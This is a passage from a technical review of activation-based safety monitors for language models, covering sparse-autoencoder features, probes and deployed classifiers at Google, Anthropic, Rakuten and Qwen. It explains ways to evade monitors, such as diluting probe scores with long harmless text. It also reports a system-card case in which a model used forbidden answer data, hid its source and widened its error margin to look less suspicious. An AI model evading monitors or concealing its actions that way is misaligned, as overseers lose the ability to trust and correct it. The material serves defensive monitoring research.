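The sparse codes changed far more by this measure, which compares how strongly features fire as well as which ones fire. But activation vectors can have high cosine similarity despite large changes. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, although only their first numbers match. Massive activations can have this effect in language models, and the autoencoder subtracts a constant vector before computing its features, which may remove part of what the two models share. Mahalanobis distance could also increase sharply after a change that barely affects cosine similarity.

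Detectors that read values are therefore probably steadier, but neither study proves it. Changes in the data also affect them. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that, among probes that estimate a model's uncertainty, linear ones can be substantially less robust than others when the test data differ from the training data. Fomin's probes on ordinary activations also did worse on unfamiliar datasets.

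### Rewording

Karne had already found that paraphrasing a text replaces about a quarter of its firing set. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated which features drop out in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature active for a text stayed active for its paraphrase.

Common features, which fire at least half the time, nearly always stayed active. Rare features, which fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time, stayed active in 65% of cases with 3,072 features and k = 32, and in 58.5% with 12,288 features and k = 128. In a further experiment that varied the two settings separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share of cases in which rare features stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the number of features made little difference.

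The firing set changes easily because many features score close to the cut-off. In the largest autoencoder, the k-th highest score was less than 0.01 above the next one in 54% of cases. Active features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text before computing the features, so the rates could differ for a monitor that processes one token at a time.

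Detector designers face a conflict. Karmacharya and colleagues' image detector and Kantamneni and colleagues' probes both worked better with more active features, but having more active features also makes the rare ones less reliable.

Even small additions to a text can switch off features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared the features active on a noun alone with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives, such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features. Many of the lost features had been active on the noun in earlier layers, and about 80% of these had scores close to zero where they disappeared, so most had weakened without being strongly suppressed.

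A feature's label can hide this problem. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Most features fired on most of the new texts, but of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that the texts these features missed were nearly always close to the originals. A feature that responds only to harmful requests may therefore miss many of them.

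Narrow tasks can be much easier to monitor. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested a single feature as a monitor for whether a particular name has a given role in a sentence. The feature perfectly separated prompts where the name had that role from prompts where it did not (AUROC 1.00), including with reworded prompts and new content.

### Retraining the autoencoder

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a feature in the other autoencoder. Only 42% of features were shared on Pythia 160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were four times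 as large.

Other studies found more agreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that 94% of features matched between GPT-2 autoencoders of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute such high figures to smaller autoencoders and to the use of ReLU, which they found more stable than the top-k rule.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, while the unstable ones more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided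 it differently.

None of this causes false alarms in a monitor that keeps the same autoencoder. If the operator replaces the autoencoder, however, the stored sets become useless, and a rule based on a particular feature may have no equivalent in the new one. An operator could also keep the seed secret to make attacks harder, but the protection would probably be partial, since Li and colleagues' altered texts had some effect on the firing sets of models they were not designed for.

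Penalizing large weights during training can make a sparse autoencoder's features more reproducible, but it leaves far fewer of them. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that the penalty raised the share of live features common to different seeds from under 2% to about 35%. It also killed around 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one case. At those rates, the number of shared features rises only from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, and that simply training a smaller autoencoder might achieve the same.

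Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several autoencoders and built a new autoencoder from the ones that reappeared most often. It had far fewer unstable features and reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

### Compressing the model

Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Duan (2026) measured how this affects the features of an autoencoder trained on the full-precision model in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*. Duan counts a feature as surviving if its activations on the same tokens before and after quantisation correlate above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower perplexity is better.

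| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 98.3% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 62.4% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 38.0% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 14.5% | +46.1% |

Quantising to 8 bits should hardly change a monitor's features. At 6 bits, about half of Gemma's features no longer pass the test, although perplexity is only 4% higher. An operator who checks only perplexity could therefore damage the monitor without noticing. Duan used simple rounding, and more careful quantisation may do less damage. The correlation does not measure how many on/off bits flip, because a feature can change in strength and still fire on the same tokens.

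Features that never fire strongly were the most fragile. At 6 bits, only 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Once Duan accounted for strength, rare features were no more fragile than frequent ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that rare features survive the removal of weights far better than frequent ones. Huang and colleagues found the opposite under paraphrase, so frequency alone is a poor guide to which features a monitor can rely on.

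How strongly a feature fires is a better guide to whether a change will switch it off. Features well above the cut-off survived paraphrases, features with high peaks survived quantisation, and synonyms did not flip the strongly active features in Li and colleagues' test. However, an on/off code gives a feature that barely fired the same weight as one that no ordinary edit would switch off.

### Wider margins and combined detectors

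Huang and colleagues tried to make the firing set harder to change by training the autoencoder to leave a wider gap at the cut-off. The share of cases with a very small gap fell from 54% to 27%, but rare features stayed active after a paraphrase 42.8% of the time, down from 58.5%. The reconstruction error also quadrupled.

They had more success with the narrower goal of keeping a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text was paraphrased. On texts not used to choose the method, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The method helped less on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the share rose by 1.7 percentage points, and made no clear difference on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers did not test it against an attacker.

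*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports much larger gains from wider margins in concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-labelled concepts and then use them to choose an answer. Training included a penalty for examples whose concepts could be altered by a small change. Once the penalty was strong enough, a score of how easily an attacker could manipulate the concepts fell from 0.507 to 0.070, and the size of the change needed to alter them rose from about 2 to more than 10 million. With a jump this large, small changes that alter the concepts may still exist but the test may have stopped finding them, as happens with gradient masking.

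Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the results to prove that small changes cannot alter the answer. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) applied it to the sparse codes of images. The method certified correct answers for 63.8% of images when the noise followed the directions in which real data vary, but for none when every feature received independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The guarantee covers only changes in those directions, and an attacker may choose others.

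Combining detectors can also help. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tested detectors of adversarial images for models that take both images and text as input. In one set of tests, a single detector using ordinary activations caught 85% to 89% of the attacks, and an ensemble of such detectors caught all of them with slightly more false alarms. Detectors applied to one particular layer were far less accurate on unfamiliar types of attack, whether they used sparse features or ordinary activations. On one image collection, the detector using ordinary activations caught almost none of these attacks.

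Adding a firing-set detector to one that uses values might make attacks harder, since an input would have to pass both. The gain could be small if the two tend to fail together, as the never-seen-feature count and Mahalanobis distance did in Johnston and colleagues' tests.

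## What monitors in deployed language models read

The best-documented monitors in deployed language models use activation values, not firing patterns. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described theirs in January 2026. Each runs a probe on activations the model already computes and can pass doubtful cases to a slower language model. One documented product, at the Japanese company Rakuten, uses sparse features. Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team also use them, but to study models and data rather than to monitor users.

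### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings shaped the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Detecting these requests is hard because a request to attack a website can look much like a request to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

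The probe uses one middle layer, which gives one activation vector per token. These vectors have to be turned into a single score for the prompt. The simplest method is to score each token with a linear probe and average the scores, but averaging fails on long prompts. Suppose each token of a harmful passage scores 8 and every other token scores −1. If 20 of a prompt's 40 tokens are harmful, the average is 3.5. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average is −0.98, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can easily add enough harmless text to lower the average this far.

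Keeping only the highest token score solves this problem but causes false alarms, because every extra token is another chance for a stray high score. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues slide a ten-token window along the prompt, compute a weighted average within each window and keep the highest average. The probe learns the weights, as an attention layer does. The table compares this design with some alternatives. "Disguised attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

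| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe, whole prompt | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 35.5% |
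| Highest single tokens, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 38.5% |
| Ten-token windows (chosen design) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |

An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well as the window design, which was trained only on short prompts, but its training took 22 times the computing resources. Kramár and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, try about 2,500 designs. It arrived at similar designs that keep the highest scores, with about the same overall error.

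The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Its overall error, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. These results do not support the claim in one of the paper's captions that the probes outperform language models, except in the case of Flash-Lite.

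The combined system uses both the probe and Flash, a language model. It accepts prompts whose probe scores fall below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and sends the rest to Flash. When it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, its error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

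### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every token while the model writes its answer, using the activations of all layers at once. If the running average of these scores crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the task. The final score is

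0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

so the probe still influences the decision after the language model has given its verdict. In tests on past jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than those of two language-model classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier therefore helped more than adding a second classifier.

Training such a probe raises a problem because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may start with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token t by

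exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where z_t is the smoothed score at that token and the sum runs over the exchange. If the score is −4 at a harmless opening and 2 at a harmful passage, the opening gets about 0.25% of the weight and the passage gets the rest. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the probe's worst false alarm.

The next table compares the system with three earlier ones. The exchange classifier is a language model that judges the answer together with the prompt. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

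| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system uses about 40 times less computing power than the exchange classifier. When two language models ran in sequence, the smaller one used most of the computing power because it had to check all traffic. The probe that replaces it uses almost none and passes on only about 5.5% of traffic.

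Anthropic measured the 0.05% by running the system on a month of real traffic. Some flagged requests may have been harmful, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first published version of the classifiers, but two of the intermediate systems flagged less.

People hired to break the system spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this their most robust system, but the vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the pair of language models, the chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts would be about 48%.

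Anthropic has extended the approach to other misuse. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*, the company introduced real-time probes on Claude's internal activity alongside Claude Opus 4.6. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's two-stage system as starting with a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreaks instead.

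### Sparse features at Rakuten

The main documented use of sparse features in a product is a detector that Rakuten and the interpretability company Goodfire built in 2025. It has a different purpose, which is to find names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents so that Rakuten can remove them before processing the messages further. Goodfire, which describes the detector in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, calls it the first known business use of sparse autoencoders as a safeguard for language models.

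The detector runs the message through a separate "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of examining the model that answers the user. The sidecar processes the message in pieces of up to 128 tokens. An autoencoder with 32,768 features encodes the activations of one middle layer, and a random forest classifies each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an e-mail address or none of these. Splitting the text limits the long-prompt problem, because activations tend to grow with its length.

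Because of privacy concerns, Goodfire could train only on invented messages. On real ones, the sparse detector found more of the personal data than detectors using ordinary activations, including attention probes. It matched a small fine-tuned language model, DeBERTa, at finding the exact boundaries of each item, but did worse when finding half of an item counted as a success.

The detector's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data. Larger models did about as well as the detector when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Goodfire notes that a probe on ordinary activations would save just as much, so the savings come from probing a small model rather than from sparsity.

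The accuracy result conflicts with the work of Fomin and of Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that ordinary activations usually generalise better. Goodfire suggests several explanations, including the bigger difference between training and real data, the smaller autoencoder and the need to classify individual tokens. Language may also matter, since the sparse detector did not beat ordinary activations on English text alone.

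This is only indirect evidence for firing sets, because the random forest receives the strength of each feature. It could still learn rules that depend only on whether a feature is on. Personal data is also easier to detect than misuse, because customers who type their address are not trying to hide it from the detector.

### On/off features in the Qwen models

Alibaba's researchers have built a detector that does use only on/off information. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is a collection of autoencoders for seven Qwen models. One application is a rule for recognising toxic text. For each feature, the researchers calculate

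share of toxic texts on which it fires − share of clean texts on which it fires.

A feature that fires on 80% of toxic texts and 3% of clean ones scores 0.77. The rule selects up to ten of the highest-scoring features and labels a text toxic if any of them fires on any token. It has no other weights or thresholds.

On English text, the rule's best F1 was above 0.90 for both models tested. The rule kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of the labelled examples. Features chosen on English text worked fairly well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The Qwen Team did not train a linear probe on the same texts for comparison.

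An F1 of 0.90 would be far too low for a monitor that blocks requests. The test for each language used 500 toxic and 500 clean texts. If precision and recall are both 90%, the rule flags 50 of the clean texts, or 10%. Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of its traffic. The rule is better suited to sorting training data, where mistakes do less harm. *Qwen-Scope* mentions live monitoring only as future work.

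The same paper represents each benchmark by the set of features that fire on at least one of its questions, then compares these sets. For example, a set of competition mathematics problems activates 63% of the features that a set of school problems activates, but the school problems activate only 10% of the features that the competition problems activate. The researchers can use such figures to find redundant tests without running the models on all of them.

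### Auditing Claude before release

Anthropic uses sparse features to examine models before release. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case from an earlier version of the model. The model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. It submitted the number without saying where it came from and widened the margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious.

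No worrying features fired when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the search was an accident. Features associated with cheating fired once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion fired as the model chose the margin of error. These firing patterns helped the auditors tell a mistake from a cover-up, though the auditors also had the model's written reasoning.

A more automated version comes closer to monitoring. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts during the later stages of training and searched them for features related to deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and other concerns. Because this happened during development, a false alarm took up some of a researcher's time but did not block a customer.

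The card also gives reasons to be careful about raising an alarm whenever a suspicious feature fires, because the same feature can fire both when the model commits a violation and when it recognizes one. A "policy violation" feature fired when the model tried to add a forbidden permission setting, but also when it acknowledged that a safety classifier had been right to block it.

How strongly a feature fires may help distinguish misbehaviour from refusal. Anthropic's researchers artificially strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a model that had been searching for login credentials it was not supposed to use. The model then searched less and refused more often. In some other cases, strengthening such features moderately made misbehaviour more common, while strengthening them further led to refusals. A code that records only whether a feature is on or off would be the same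 at both strengths. However, these changes were artificial, and the features may work differently when they become strong on their own.

### Storage and computing costs

Firing sets take little storage. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* offers an autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which 50 are active for each token. Listing the active features takes 100 bytes, while storing the layer's 4,096 activations at 16 bits each takes 8,192 bytes. A million stored examples would take 100 megabytes instead of 8.2 gigabytes. This is an advantage over a nearest-neighbour detector that stores activations, but a linear probe needs only about 8 kilobytes, however many examples it was trained on, and has no stored examples to search.

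Most of the computation goes into finding the firing set. The encoder multiplies 4,096 activations by the weights of 65,536 features, which takes about 540 million operations per token. The language model itself takes about 16 billion, so encoding one layer adds about 3%. Encoding all 36 layers would take about 19 billion operations, more than running the model. A linear probe on all 36 layers would take about 295,000 operations.

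The relative increase in computation is larger for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, which takes roughly 6 billion operations. Its widest autoencoder also takes about 540 million operations, so encoding one layer adds about 9%.

A monitor that watches only a few features can avoid most of this computation with a ReLU autoencoder, because whether a feature fires depends only on its own score. Under the top-k rule, the monitor has to compute the scores of all the features to know which ones fire. An operator could replace the rule with a fixed cut-off, but would then need to check that the detector still works.

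### Setting a very low false-alarm rate

Counts of bits are hard to tune to the very low false-alarm rates that a deployed monitor needs. The digit monitor of Cheng and colleagues, for example, allowed only whole-number Hamming distances as thresholds. A continuous score lets the operator choose almost any rate, if there is enough harmless data to measure it.

To be 95% confident that a false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, an operator would have to see no alarms in about 6,000 harmless prompts. A test with 500 harmless texts, like the one for the Qwen rule, is too small to establish such a low rate.

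A two-stage system relaxes this requirement for the first detector. Anthropic's probe can flag 5.5% of traffic because a better classifier checks those exchanges before the system blocks anything. A firing-set detector could play the same role, and its coarse settings would matter less there. But it would still have to catch nearly all attacks, since the second stage checks only what the first one flags. It would also have to compete with a linear probe that needs far less compute.

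### Moving a monitor to a new model

Developers update their models often, and a monitor built for one version may not work on the next. A probe's weights apply to particular activations, which have different meanings in a separately trained model. A firing-set detector also depends on an autoencoder, and *Qwen-Scope* trains a separate one for every layer of every model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models, while products usually use versions trained to follow instructions.

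In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026), Bakker and Louizos describe a way to reuse one model's probe on another. They run a few hundred example texts, called anchors, through both models. They describe each new text by the angles between its activation vector and those of the anchors. These angles may be similar in both models even if the models represent information differently.

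For example, suppose a text has the activation vector (1, 0) and two anchors have (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles between the text and the anchors are 45 and 90 degrees. If another model represents the same texts rotated by a quarter turn, the vectors become (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles stay the same. A probe trained on the angles would therefore work unchanged on the second model, unlike one trained on the original vectors. Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so that they don't have to match layers between models of different depths.

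The transfer requires no labelled examples for the new model, only one run over the anchors. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC margin over the chance level of 0.5. In one test of detecting unsafe exchanges, the AUROC fell from 0.949 within the same model to 0.864 after transfer, and in another it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. The method also worked better than ordinary probes after model updates. But it sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model would have worked. On one set of trivia questions, the average AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

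The AUROC understates how much such drops matter at strict thresholds. Bakker and Louizos also measured how many cases the probes caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but that rate is 200 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flags. An operator could at least reset the alarm threshold without labels by running the transferred probe on ordinary traffic and choosing a score that few requests exceed.

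The method uses continuous values, but a similar one might work for firing sets. Each text could be described by the Jaccard overlap between its firing set and each anchor's, so the features would not need to match between models. Both models would still need an autoencoder, and harmless rewording would change the overlaps.

Rakuten's sidecar detector reads the activations of a separate Llama model, so Rakuten can replace the model that answers its customers without retraining the detector. But running the second model costs money, and the detector cannot find a backdoor or other unusual process inside the customer-facing model, because it doesn't read that model's activations.
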